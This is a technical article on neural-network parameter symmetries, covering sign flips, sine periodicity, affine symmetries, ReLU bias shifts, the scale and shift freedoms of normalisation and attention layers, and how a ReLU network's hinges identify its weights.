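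The theorem requires connections that are "convergent and nondegenerate". Some such condition is necessary, because the total outgoing weight of two identical hidden units can be split between them in any proportion without changing the network's function, whatever their activation function. If the units' incoming weight vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many inputs as hidden units, an experimenter can vary one unit's weighted input while holding the others fixed. This makes it much harder for changes in one unit to be offset by changes in others.

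An experimenter also cannot distinguish exact equivalence from a sufficiently close approximation. In simulations with a finite amount of noisy data, DiMattina and Zhang found that parameters traded off approximately even with other activation functions. For example, far below a logistic unit's threshold, logistic(z) is almost equal to e^z, so the trade that is exact for an exponential unit almost works. Suppose the unit has an outgoing weight of 100, and we halve this weight and add ln 2, or about 0.69, to the bias.

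| Original weighted input z | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.669 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 46.8 |

If every input in the data gives the unit a weighted input near −5, moderate noise hides the difference between a low threshold with a small outgoing weight and a high threshold with a large outgoing weight. A single input that strongly activates the unit distinguishes the two cases.

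DiMattina and Zhang's later review, *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, gives two simulated examples. In the first, they tried to recover the incoming weight w and outgoing weight v of one hidden unit from noisy responses. When the inputs were between −0.5 and 0.5, the unit's activation function was close to a power function of degree α, and the estimates from different datasets were scattered along the curve v·w^α = constant. The estimates were close to the true values when the inputs were between −2 and 2.

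The second example concerns a threshold. An inhibitory unit suppressed an output unit with a sigmoid response, so random inputs drove the output unit only through a part of its range that resembled an exponential. The estimates of its bias and weight therefore followed the exponential trade-off. Inputs designed to be informative about the parameters drove the unit through its full range, which made it possible to recover both. More random inputs would have improved the estimates only slowly, because they would have driven the unit through the same limited part of its range.

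*Adaptive Stimulus Design for Dynamic Recurrent Neural Network Models* tested designed inputs on a recurrent network with one excitatory and one inhibitory unit. Each of 100 simulated trials used 120 stimuli to estimate eight parameters from the excitatory unit's spikes. Designed stimuli improved some estimates much more than others. Estimates of the excitatory unit's input weight had a standard deviation of 0.036 with designed stimuli and 0.039 with random ones. For the inhibitory unit's connection to itself, whose true value was 0.4, the standard deviations were 0.199 and 0.374. The study treated the units' activation functions, including their thresholds, as known. The results are therefore evidence that the choice of inputs matters for recovering weights, and estimation would have been harder with unknown thresholds.

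### Sign flips and periodic shifts

Ruling out gradual changes still leaves jumps. A tanh unit allows one jump, the sign flip described earlier:

a·tanh(wx + b) = (−a)·tanh(−wx − b).

A logistic unit allows the same flip if the next bias changes too. Because logistic(−z) = 1 − logistic(z), flipping all the signs changes the contribution by a constant equal to the old outgoing weight. For example,

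3·logistic(2x − 1) + 1 = −3·logistic(−2x + 1) + 4.

At x = 1 both sides equal 3.19. The left unit's output is above one half when x is above 0.5, and the right unit's output is above one half when x is below 0.5. So a unit that seems to detect large x in one network detects small x in an equivalent network.

Theiss and colleagues call tanh and the logistic function "constant-odd", which means that each is a constant c plus an odd function. The constant is 0 for tanh and ½ for the logistic function. Flipping the signs of a unit's bias and its incoming and outgoing weights preserves the network's function if 2c times the old outgoing weight is added to the next bias. The step function is also constant-odd, with c = ½. Qin and colleagues use the identity σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1 for it, and set σ(0) to ½ so that the identity also holds at zero. A search for scale factors alone can easily miss the flip.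 *Interfaces and Modules* correctly reports that the logistic function has no nontrivial scaling, but lists a sign flip only for odd functions.

A ReLU unit cannot be flipped on its own. Since ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z, replacing z with −z leaves a term a·z, where a is the unit's outgoing weight. This term varies with the input, so a constant bias cannot absorb it. The same holds for GELU and SiLU. The leftover terms of several flipped units can cancel, which a later section covers along with the other freedoms of ReLU networks.

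Sine units have more freedom. Designers use them in networks that represent images or physical fields, and a sine unit can shift its bias by a full period without any other change. All four of these expressions are equal for every x:

- 2·sin(3x + 1)
- 2·sin(3x + 7.28), with 2π added to the bias
- −2·sin(3x + 4.14), with π added to the bias and the outgoing sign flipped
- 2·sin(−3x + 2.14), with the incoming weight's sign flipped and the bias b replaced by π − b

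The second and fourth changes involve only the unit's incoming parameters. Zhao and colleagues separate these symmetries, where the activation function gives the same output before and after the change, from those that need a correction in the outgoing weights. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) combines the two changes into one formula for a sine layer. Each unit's output stays the same if the unit keeps the signs of its incoming weights and bias and adds any even multiple of π to the bias, or if it flips those signs and adds any odd multiple.

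Because sine repeats every 2π, a sine unit's bias has infinitely many equivalent values, and a large one has no special significance. Biases between 0 and 2π cover every case. *FastLSQ* (2026), a method for solving differential equations with randomly chosen sine units, draws its biases from this range. It also notes that a shift of π/2 turns a sine into a cosine, which no change to one outgoing weight can undo.

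Two sine units can do what one cannot. The identity

2·sin(3x + 1) = 1.08·sin(3x) + 1.68·sin(3x + π/2)

expresses a unit with bias 1 through two units with biases 0 and π/2. More generally, if two sine units have the same incoming weights, their biases can move continuously while their outgoing weights adjust, as long as the biases do not differ by a multiple of π. The equation for a single unit does not reveal this freedom.

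### A theory of affine symmetries

Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, developed a theory that includes such combinations. They define an affine symmetry of an activation function σ as a set of numbers αᵢ, βᵢ, γᵢ and ζ for which

α₁·σ(β₁t + γ₁) + … + αₙ·σ(βₙt + γₙ) = ζ for every t.

The definition also requires that no proper subset of the terms, together with a constant, is linearly dependent. This excludes symmetries that are sums of simpler ones. Each affine symmetry describes a small network with one hidden layer and a constant output. Moving some terms to the other side of the equation gives two groups of units that can replace each other if the next layer's bias absorbs the constant difference between them.

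The tanh flip comes from tanh(t) + tanh(−t) = 0, and the logistic flip from logistic(t) + logistic(−t) = 1. A symmetry can also change the number of units. Vlačić and Bölcskei's example is the clipped ReLU, which limits the output of a ReLU to at most 1. Call it C(t). Then

C(t) = ½·C(2t) + ½·C(2t − 1).

At t = 0.7, the right-hand side is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7. One unit can therefore split into two, and one of these can split again, so infinitely many networks of different sizes compute the same function.

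Vlačić and Bölcskei use a lemma by Sussmann, which establishes that the only affine symmetries of tanh are the sign flip and the trivial one, in which a term cancels an exact copy of itself. They show how the argument works by extending the functions to complex numbers. The extended tanh has poles, points where it becomes infinite, evenly spaced along the imaginary axis. The poles of tanh(wx + b) lie on a vertical line through −b/w and are spaced π/|w| apart.

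If several such units add up to a constant, their poles must cancel. Among the units whose poles share a vertical line, those with the largest |w| have poles closer to the real axis than any pole of the others. Only another unit with the same |w| and the same b/w can cancel these poles, and such a unit is a copy or a sign-flipped copy. The function therefore determines each unit's weight and bias up to a joint change of sign. The unit's output also crosses zero at −b/w, so treating this point as a tanh unit's location is not just a convention.

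A deep network could output zero everywhere for reasons that can't be found in any single layer. Vlačić and Bölcskei first simplify each network until no affine symmetry can remove another unit and every unit has a path to the output. In their main theorem, they prove that affine symmetries connect all simplified networks that compute the same function if and only if the only simplified network that outputs zero everywhere is the empty one. They compare this to linear algebra, where a linear map sends different vectors to different results exactly when it sends only the zero vector to zero.

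They proved that tanh meets this condition, so reordering neurons and flipping signs are the only parameter changes that preserve the function of a simplified tanh network of any depth. Charles Fefferman had earlier proved this for fully connected networks with further restrictions, including that no bias is zero and that certain ratios of weights are not simple fractions. The new proof doesn't require these restrictions and also covers networks whose connections skip layers, but it assumes that the function is known on every possible input, not just on a finite dataset.

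The functions that different units compute are linearly independent when none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Zhang (2024), in *Linear Independence of Generalized Neurons and Related Functions*, completely characterises when this holds for units in networks of any depth and width. The result covers generic analytic activation functions, which are smooth functions without exceptional coincidences.

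ReLU falls outside both results. Its rescaling does fit Vlačić and Bölcskei's definition, since ReLU(2t) − 2·ReLU(t) = 0. So does an identity that Qin and colleagues use to build a constant out of four units:

For every t and every k > 0, ReLU(t + k/2) − ReLU(t − k/2) + ReLU(−t + k/2) − ReLU(−t − k/2) = k.

With k = 5, four ReLU units can thus replace an output bias of 5. But affine symmetries do not account for every case in which two ReLU networks compute the same function, because some simplified networks that are not empty still output zero. A small example is ReLU(ReLU(t)) − ReLU(t), which is zero because the inner ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the outer one changes nothing. This identity spans two layers, and one-layer identities cannot generate it. Vlačić and Bölcskei show that leaky ReLU, the absolute value and the clipped ReLU fail the condition as well. They also leave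 out identities whose right-hand side is a linear function of t, such as ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t.

### A ReLU unit that is always active

We cannot shift a ReLU unit's output on all inputs, but we can on a set of inputs where its weighted input never falls below zero. The unit is linear on that set, so the last row of the earlier table of trades applies. We can subtract s from its bias and add a·s to the next bias, where a is the outgoing weight.

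Suppose that x always lies between 0 and 4 and that the network computes

y = 2·ReLU(x + 5) + 1.

The unit is active on all these inputs, so y = 2x + 11. Moving the whole bias of 5 into the next layer gives 2·ReLU(x) + 11. Raising the unit's bias to 100 instead gives 2·ReLU(x + 100) − 189. The three networks have thresholds of −5, 0 and −100, and they give the same output wherever all three units are active.

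| Input x | 2·ReLU(x + 5) + 1 | 2·ReLU(x) + 11 | 2·ReLU(x + 100) − 189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| −3 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| −7 | 1 | 11 | −3 |

At x = −3 the unit in the second network is off, and the network's output no longer follows the line. At x = −7 the original unit is also off, while the third is still on, so all three networks disagree. The shift moved the unit's hinge, the input at which it switches between off and on. The hinge's position doesn't affect the outputs as long as no input reaches it.

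Lowering the bias too far changes the function. If we reduce it to −1 and raise the next bias to 13, the output at x = 0 is 13 instead of 11, because the hinge has moved to x = 1, inside the range of inputs. The largest shift that preserves the function equals the unit's smallest weighted input over that range, including the original bias.

For a unit in the first layer, we can compute this minimum directly from known limits on the inputs. If every input lies between 0 and 1, the smallest weighted input is the bias plus the sum of the negative weights. A unit with weights (2, −1) and bias 1.5 reaches its minimum of 0.5 at the input (0, 1). If its outgoing weight is 3, we can lower its bias to 1 and raise the next unit's bias by 1.5 without changing the output on any allowed input.

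A shift based on the minimum measured on a dataset is guaranteed to preserve the output only on that dataset. If the smallest weighted input in the data were 0.8, shifting by 0.8 would lower the unit's bias to 0.7 and raise the next bias by 2.4. On the input (0, 1), which is not in the data, the unit contributed 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 before the shift. After the shift, its weighted input is −0.3, so the unit outputs 0 and the next layer receives 2.4 from the raised bias instead of 1.5. Engineers accept a small risk of such errors when they absorb biases into the next layer before quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits.

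Always-active units also explain why Qin and colleagues do not need extremely low thresholds. Once the incoming weights have length 1, the ReLU units whose thresholds are too low for any input to switch them off together contribute a linear function plus a constant. The constant is the sum of each unit's bias times its outgoing weight. Two ReLU units with zero bias can compute the linear function, because ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u. These two units and the constant can therefore replace all the always-active units on these inputs, however many there were and however large their biases.

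## Scale and shift freedoms in normalisation layers and attention

Moving a ReLU unit's bias into the next layer preserves the network's function only on inputs that keep the unit active. Normalisation layers and attention, which most modern networks contain, allow shifts that preserve the function on every input. Some of these shifts, and some rescalings, require no change to any other parameter.

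### Batch normalisation

A normalisation layer brings activations to a standard size, which makes deep networks easier to train. Batch normalisation does this for each unit separately. During training, it takes the unit's weighted inputs z over a mini-batch, the group of examples that the network processes together, and computes their mean μ and variance v. It then outputs

γ·(z − μ)/√(v + ε) + β,

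where the gain γ and the offset β are trainable parameters and ε is a small constant, such as 0.00001, that prevents division by zero.

Leave ε aside for now. If we multiply the unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive λ and then add c to the bias, z becomes λz + c. The mean becomes λμ + c and the standard deviation √v becomes λ√v, so

(λz + c − λμ − c)/(λ√v) = (z − μ)/√v.

Normalisation turns weighted inputs of 1, 3 and 5 into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Doubling them and adding 10 gives 12, 16 and 20, which normalise to the same values, so no later layer has to compensate. Zhao and colleagues therefore put this rescaling in the same class as changes that affect only a unit's incoming parameters, such as shifting a sine unit's input by a full period.

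The bias before batch normalisation has no effect, and the offset β replaces it. If γ is positive and a ReLU follows, the unit switches on when z is more than −β/γ standard deviations above its mean. With γ = 2 and β = −1, it switches on half a standard deviation above the mean. Multiplying γ and β by the same positive number and dividing the outgoing weights by it preserves both this threshold and the network's function. A ReLU unit with batch normalisation thus has two free factors and a free bias, while an ordinary ReLU unit has one free factor.

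After training, a batch normalisation layer usually replaces the mini-batch mean and variance with stored averages. These are constants, so they do not adjust when the weights change. If we add 10 to a bias that feeds into the layer, we must also add 10 to the corresponding stored mean to keep the network's output the same.

With stored averages, batch normalisation only multiplies z by a constant and adds another, so we can fold it into the layer before it. Take a unit with weight 3, bias 5, stored mean 11, stored standard deviation 2, gain 4 and offset 1. It computes

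4·(3x + 5 − 11)/2 + 1 = 6x − 11,

so a unit with weight 6, bias −11 and no normalisation can replace it.

### Layer normalisation and RMSNorm

Transformers usually normalise each token's vector on its own, where a token is a word or part of a word. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates from each coordinate and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared coordinate. Both then apply a gain to each coordinate, and layer normalisation usually adds an offset. With gains of 1 and no offsets, the results for three related vectors are:

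| Input vector | After layer normalisation | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 6) | (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) | (0.27, 0.54, 1.62) |
| (2, 4, 12), doubled | (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) | (0.27, 0.54, 1.62) |
| (11, 12, 16), 10 added | (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) | (0.83, 0.91, 1.21) |

Layer normalisation cancels a factor and a constant shared by all coordinates of its input, while RMSNorm cancels only the shared factor. Batch normalisation cancels a separate factor and constant for each coordinate, which the other two do not.

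If a linear layer Wx + b feeds directly into layer normalisation, we can add the same vector u to every row of W and the same number c to every bias without changing the output of the normalisation. This adds u·x + c to every coordinate, which the normalisation removes even though it varies with the input. A layer with n inputs therefore has n + 1 free shifts, as well as one free factor that scales all its weights and biases together.

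In a transformer, the input to a normalisation layer is normally the residual stream, the running sum that the residual connections carry from block to block. Scaling a single block's output would change the direction of this sum, which normalisation does not undo, so everything that enters the stream must be scaled by the same factor. If every block normalises the stream before using it, and a final normalisation comes before the network's output, we can multiply the initial token vectors and every block's output weights and biases by the same λ.

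Layer normalisation also leaves some freedom in the weights that follow it. Before the gain and offset are applied, the normalised coordinates always sum to zero. If the gains are all 1 and the offsets are all 0, adding the same number to all of a following unit's weights therefore does not change the unit's output. For example, the weights (3, 4, 5) and (13, 14, 15) give the same output. RMSNorm lacks this freedom because its normalised coordinates need not sum to zero.

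### Folding gains and offsets into the next layer

The gain and offset turn a normalised coordinate h′ into γh′ + β, so they fold into the next layer by the previous section's shift rule, with r = γ and s = β. Each weight is multiplied by its input's gain, and the offsets, multiplied by the original weights, are added to the bias. For instance, a unit with weights 3 and 4 and bias 1, whose inputs have gains 2 and 0.5 and offsets 1 and −1, is equivalent to a unit with weights 6 and 2, bias 1 + 3 − 4 = 0, and no gains or offsets on its inputs.

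We can therefore multiply each gain by any nonzero factor and add any constant to each offset, provided that every layer that takes the normalised vector as input makes the matching change. These layers need biases to absorb the offsets. Folding fails if the vector also goes into a shortcut without weights, as in transformers that normalise after adding a block's output rather than before the block. Some models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to compute the final scores. Folding the last gains into the score computation requires a separate copy of the matrix for each use.

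RMSNorm allows a wider class of changes once we have folded its gains. Rotating a vector does not change its root mean square, so we can rotate the whole residual stream and undo the rotation in the weights around it. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that if the gains stay in place and no two coordinates have equal gains in every layer, we can only reorder coordinates and flip their signs. Sweeney checked five public language models and found no such pair of coordinates. Layer normalisation rules out flipping the signs of individual coordinates, because this changes the mean. Such flips changed GPT-2's output scores by up to 105.8, whereas permitted changes moved the scores of seven other models by at most 0.00013.

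### How the stabilising constant limits scale invariance

With ε included, multiplying the input of a normalisation layer by λ gives

λ(x − μ)/√(λ²v + ε) = (x − μ)/√(v + ε/λ²).

Rescaling the input by λ therefore has the same effect as dividing ε by λ². The output stays exactly the same only if we also multiply ε by λ². Otherwise it stays approximately the same as long as the variance remains much larger than ε. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, the normalised output shrinks as follows.

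| Factor λ | Variance after rescaling | Fall in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 70% |

Scaling the weights by a large factor causes almost no error, because ε was already negligible. Adding a constant of any size causes no error, because it does not change the variance. The bias before batch normalisation is therefore exactly redundant, but the scale of the weights is only approximately redundant. RMSNorm uses the same formula with μ = 0 and the mean square in place of v.

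### Attention and the softmax shift

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, set it out step by step. From the vector xᵢ of each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, here with biases:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ + b_Q, kᵢ = W_K xᵢ + b_K, vᵢ = W_V xᵢ + b_V.

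The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ scores how relevant token j is to token i. Most models divide the scores by a fixed number, which we can treat as part of W_Q and b_Q. The softmax function then turns the scores for token i into positive attention weights that sum to one:

αᵢⱼ = e^(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ e^(qᵢ·kₘ).

The head averages the values with these weights, and an output matrix W_O maps the average back to the residual stream. A layer usually has several heads, and it sums their outputs and adds one output bias b_O.

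Adding the same constant c to every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by e^c, so the attention weights do not change. Scores of 1, 2 and 4 give weights of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, and so do scores of 101, 102 and 104. Softmax has no scale freedom, however. Doubling the scores to 2, 4 and 8 gives 0.002, 0.018 and 0.980, which concentrates the weights much more sharply on the third token.

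The same shift exists at the output of a network that uses softmax to turn its final scores, called logits, into probabilities. Zhao and colleagues note that we can add the same vector to every logit's weights without changing the probabilities. We can also add the same number to every logit's bias. These changes preserve the network's function if we take its output to be the probabilities, but not if we take it to be the logits.

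### Key, query and value biases

A key bias b_K adds qᵢ·b_K to query i's score for every token j. This term doesn't depend on j, so softmax cancels it. A query bias b_Q adds b_Q·kⱼ, which generally differs between keys and so changes the attention weights.

The query (1, 2) has scores of 1 and 2 with the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding a key bias of (3, −1) raises both scores by 3 − 2 = 1, to 2 and 3, so the attention weights stay the same. Using (3, −1) as the query bias instead changes the query to (4, 1) and the scores to 4 and 1, so the first token now receives more weight than the second.

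*Multi-Head Attention* (2020) derives this by multiplying out the scores, and notes that the query bias adds a term to each score that depends on the key's content but not on the query's token. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, also proved that the key bias is redundant and supported this with experiments on language tasks. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, examined the gradients while training a small language model on Shakespeare's text. With each training method, the key bias's gradient was zero up to rounding error, while the query bias's was small but distinguishable from zero.

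Folding the offset β of a preceding layer normalisation into the attention layer adds W_Kβ to the key bias. The key bias has no effect on the attention weights, so β influences them only through the queries.

A value bias does have an effect, but the output bias can take it over. Because the attention weights sum to one,

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(vⱼ + b_V) = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ + b_V.

The value bias b_V adds the same vector, W_O b_V, to every token, so we can remove b_V and add W_O b_V to b_O. With several heads, only the sum of these vectors and b_O matters. Namazifar and colleagues argue that the value bias has a more prominent role than the query bias. This is compatible with the value bias being redundant, because their attention module consists of the query, key and value transformations and has no output bias that could replace it.

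The argument fails if the attention weights do not sum to one. This can happen when a model applies dropout to them, a training technique that sets randomly chosen numbers to zero. Dropout is normally off after training. Removing the redundant biases saves little memory. An attention layer with 768-dimensional token vectors and heads of the usual size has 768 key biases and 768 value biases, compared with about 2.4 million weights.

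### Why a key bias can matter with RoPE

The cancellation of the key bias depends on the score being a plain dot product. Many recent language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which encodes a token's position by rotating its query and key. RoPE divides a head's D coordinates into D/2 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position, with a different speed for each pair. If Rᵢ is the rotation for position i, the score is

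(Rᵢqᵢ)·(Rⱼkⱼ) = qᵢᵀRⱼ₋ᵢkⱼ,

which depends on position only through the distance between the two tokens.

A key bias now adds qᵢᵀRⱼ₋ᵢb_K to the score of token j. This term varies with j even if all the tokens have the same content, so softmax no longer cancels it, and the bias favours tokens at certain distances from the query. Suppose a head has a single pair of coordinates that rotates by 90 degrees per position, and that the query before rotation and the key bias are both (1, 0). The bias then adds 1 to the score of the token at the query's own position, 0 to that of the token before it and −1 to that of the token before that.

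Models with RoPE normally add the key bias before rotating the key. If a model added it afterwards, the extra term would be (Rᵢqᵢ)·b_K, which is the same for every j and would cancel as before.

If there is also a query bias, the score contains the term b_QᵀRⱼ₋ᵢb_K, which depends only on distance. The blog post *The Amazing Effect of the Bias Term* observes that this term tends to decrease with distance, and links the resulting focus on nearby tokens to better performance on texts longer than those in training. Whether the term decreases in a particular head depends on the two bias vectors, so RoPE alone does not guarantee this effect.

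RoPE leaves the values alone, so the value bias still merges with the output bias.

### Changes of basis inside an attention head

Multiplying a head's query weights and bias by a nonzero number c and dividing its key weights and bias by c preserves every attention score. The same scaling works for the value and output weights, since the output depends on the product W_O W_V. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) confirms that both scalings also work in models with RoPE and RMSNorm. We therefore learn nothing about a head from the size of its query weights alone, and importance scores that use gradients with respect to those weights can also depend on the arbitrary choice of c.

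These scalings are special cases of a much larger freedom. For any invertible D × D matrix S, we can replace

W_Q by S W_Q and W_K by S⁻ᵀW_K,

where S⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The scores stay the same because

(Sq)·(S⁻ᵀk) = qᵀSᵀS⁻ᵀk = q·k.

The query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have score 3 + 2 = 5. If S adds the second coordinate to the first, the query becomes (3, 2). The matrix S⁻ᵀ subtracts the first coordinate from the second, so the key becomes (3, −2), and the score is still 9 − 4 = 5. The biases must be transformed in the same way as the weights.

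François and Ravera list only rotations and reflections for queries and keys, because they multiply both by the same matrix. Using a different matrix for the keys allows any invertible S. We can likewise replace W_V by S W_V and W_O by W_O S⁻¹, where this S is chosen independently of the one for queries and keys. A head allows such mixing because it applies no activation function to its queries, keys or values, whereas the activation function in an ordinary hidden layer rules out most of it.

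Morrow counts D² free parameters in each head for the query–key pair and another D² for the value–output pair. If H heads share the width of the token vectors equally, the free parameters make up 1/(2H) of the layer's weights. With 12 heads and vectors of width 768, D is 64 and 98,304 of the 2,359,296 weights are free, or about 4 per cent. With a single head of full width, half of the weights would be free.

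Despite this redundancy, the head needs separate query and key matrices to compute its full range of functions. The query and key weights of one such 64-dimensional head contain 98,304 numbers, of which 4,096 are free, so the function can depend on the other 94,208. Setting W_Q equal to W_K would leave only 49,152. *Your Query Is My Key* (SS, 2026) shows that this would also make the score between any two tokens the same in both directions and prevent a token's score with itself from being negative.

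### RoPE and shared keys reduce the freedom

With RoPE, a rotation comes between the query and the key, and S cancels only if it commutes with that rotation at every distance. Within each pair of coordinates, S can therefore only rotate by some angle and multiply both coordinates by the same positive factor, as Bento (2026) describes in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*. Because different pairs rotate at different speeds, S cannot mix them, which *GaugeRoPE* (2026) also proves.

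Each pair thus has two free numbers, so a head has D in total instead of D², or 128 instead of 16,384 for D = 128. Doubling one coordinate of the queries and halving the same coordinate of the keys no longer preserves the scores, unless we do the same to the other coordinate in the pair. The value–output freedom remains complete, so *GaugeQuant* (2026), a compression method, rotates only values and outputs within heads.

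Many models also let several query heads share one key head and one value head, which saves memory. All query heads in such a group must use the same S, because they have only one key matrix to cancel it. The output weights of the group must likewise all cancel the same change to the shared values. Llama-2-70B, a language model with RoPE, has 64 query heads and 8 key heads per layer, with D = 128. Morrow's formulas give the number of free query–key parameters in one layer under each design:

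| Design | Calculation | Free query–key parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys, no RoPE | 64 × 128² | 1,048,576 |
| Shared keys, no RoPE | 8 × 128² | 131,072 |
| Shared keys and RoPE | 8 × 128 | 1,024 |

### When two attention layers are equivalent

Reordering the heads also preserves a layer's function, since the layer adds up their outputs. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that reorderings and the changes of basis above account for every equivalence between almost all single attention layers. They restate an earlier theorem for plain attention and prove its counterpart for RoPE. Both theorems concern layers without biases that agree on all sequences of every length, and both require two conditions:

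- All query, key, value and output matrices have full rank, so that none of a head's D dimensions goes unused.
- No two heads in a layer have the same score matrix W_QᵀW_K. With RoPE, the score matrix changes with distance. Two heads may then agree at some distances but not at all of them, and no score matrix may be zero.

Two layers with the same function then have the same number of heads, and reordering the heads and changing the basis in each one turns one layer into the other. Adding a position vector to each token's input, as in the original transformer, does not affect this result, because it only shifts the inputs and the two layers must still give the same output on all of them.

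The second condition is necessary because heads with the same score matrix have identical attention weights. They apply their W_O W_V products to the same average, so only the sum of the products affects the output, and we can divide that sum between the heads in many ways. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) merges such heads and removes any whose combined contribution is zero. It then proves that the function determines the remaining list of score matrices and value contributions.

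The proof resembles the pole argument for tanh networks. On certain three-token inputs, a head's output varies with a number t in proportion to e^(st)/(2 + e^(st)), where s depends on the score matrix. This function has poles at complex values of t, and different nonzero values of s put them in different places. Heads with different score matrices therefore cannot cancel each other on all inputs.

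Comparing two finite lists of matrices is enough to decide whether two parameter settings of these layers are equivalent. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), published seven months earlier, had raised the question of whether any procedure could decide equivalence.

Almost all settings satisfy the rank condition, but training could in principle lead to one of the exceptions. Morrow found no loss of rank in the query and key matrices during the small training runs, which is limited evidence that training avoids them. RoPE layers have fewer redundancies than plain attention, so their functions vary in more independent directions. Tran and colleagues also conclude from this that RoPE layers can compute a strictly larger class of functions, but the count does not show that they can compute every function plain attention can. For example, a RoPE head cannot have nonzero scores that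 are independent of distance.

These freedoms affect comparisons between trained models. Tran and colleagues trained the first attention layer of six-layer image and text models several times from different starting points, keeping the other layers fixed. They measured how much the loss rose along the straight line between two sets of trained weights. Matching the order of the heads left 62 to 91 per cent of this rise. Aligning the bases inside the heads as well left 7 to 12 per cent, so much of the apparent difference between the layers was a difference in basis.

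A finite number of measurements can also be enough to identify the function. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves that 2q + 1 randomly chosen inputs are enough for a stack of attention layers with q parameters and no normalisation or feed-forward layers. With access to each layer's output and carefully chosen inputs, d(2h + 1) + 1 inputs are enough for almost every stack, where d is the width of the token vectors and h is the largest number of heads in a layer. For one layer with 12 heads and width 768, this reduces the number from 4,718,593 to 19,201. Identifying the function still leaves the bases inside the heads free.

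The complete list of equivalences is still unknown for deep networks. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) describes the question as open for deep networks of softmax attention layers, even without shortcuts or normalisation. All the freedoms of a single layer carry over to a deep network, but there may be others that involve several layers.

| Component | Free scale | Free shift | What breaks or limits it |
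|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | One factor for each unit's incoming weights | Each unit's bias before the normalisation | Unchanged stored averages; ε, for scale only |
| Layer normalisation | One factor for the whole input vector | One constant added to all coordinates | Different factors or constants for different coordinates; ε, for scale only |
| RMSNorm | One factor for the whole input vector | None | Different factors for different coordinates; ε |
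| Gains and offsets | One factor per gain, cancelled in the next weights | Each offset, moved into the next bias | A shortcut that carries the normalised vector; no bias in the next layer |
| Softmax | None | One constant added to all scores | Using the scores themselves as output |
| Query and key | Reciprocal factors, or any invertible change of basis | Key bias | RoPE, for both; shared keys, for scale and basis |
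| Value and output | Reciprocal factors, or any invertible change of basis | Value bias, moved into the output bias | Shared values, for scale and basis; attention weights that do not sum to one, for the bias |

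## What the function fixes in a ReLU network

Knowing a ReLU network's output for every possible input is not enough to recover its weights and biases exactly, because rescaling and reordering its units can change these parameters without changing the function. In many networks these are the only ambiguities, because each ReLU unit produces a visible bend in the function.

### Hinges in a network with one hidden layer

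A unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight a switches between off and on at its hinge, the set of inputs where w·x + b = 0. The hinge is a line with two inputs and a plane with three. The network's output bends there if a is not zero and no other unit has the same hinge.

The position of the hinge fixes w and b up to a common factor. For example, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 = 0 and 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 10 = 0 describe the same line. The sharpness of the bend gives one more number, a‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. As the input moves straight away from the hinge on the active side, the weighted input grows at the rate ‖w‖, so the output's slope in that direction changes by a‖w‖ at the hinge. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove this formula in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* and show that the changes add up if several units share a hinge.

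Rescaling multiplies a unit's incoming weights w and bias b by λ and divides its outgoing weight a by λ, so the product a‖w‖ stays the same. A slope change of 10 can come from incoming weights of length 5 and an outgoing weight of 2, or from incoming weights of length 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 20, with the same output for every input. The function also fixes the hinge's distance from the zero input, |b|/‖w‖, but not b itself.

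The following network has two inputs, three hidden units and one output, or 2–3–1 for short:

y = 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5) − 4·ReLU(x₁ + 1) + 1.5·ReLU(2x₂ − 6) + 7

| Hinge | Length of w | Slope change | Change in gradient, crossing upwards or to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5 | 5 | 10 | (6, 8) |
| x₁ = −1 | 1 | −4 | (−4, 0) |
| x₂ = 3 | 2 | 3 | (0, 3) |

The observer can measure everything in this table except the lengths, but cannot tell from the hinges which side each unit is active on. Switching a ReLU unit's active side changes the output only by a linear function, so the hinge and the slope change stay the same (see the section on shifting).

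The gradient at a single point settles the matter here. Around the input (−2, 0) the output is flat. If some of the units faced the other way, they would be active at this point, and the gradient there would be minus the sum of their vectors in the last column. No selection of these vectors adds up to (0, 0), so all three units must be off. The output at this point is 7, which is therefore the output bias. With incoming weights of length 1, the observer's reconstruction is

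y = 10·ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 1) − 4·ReLU(x₁ + 1) + 3·ReLU(x₂ − 3) + 7.

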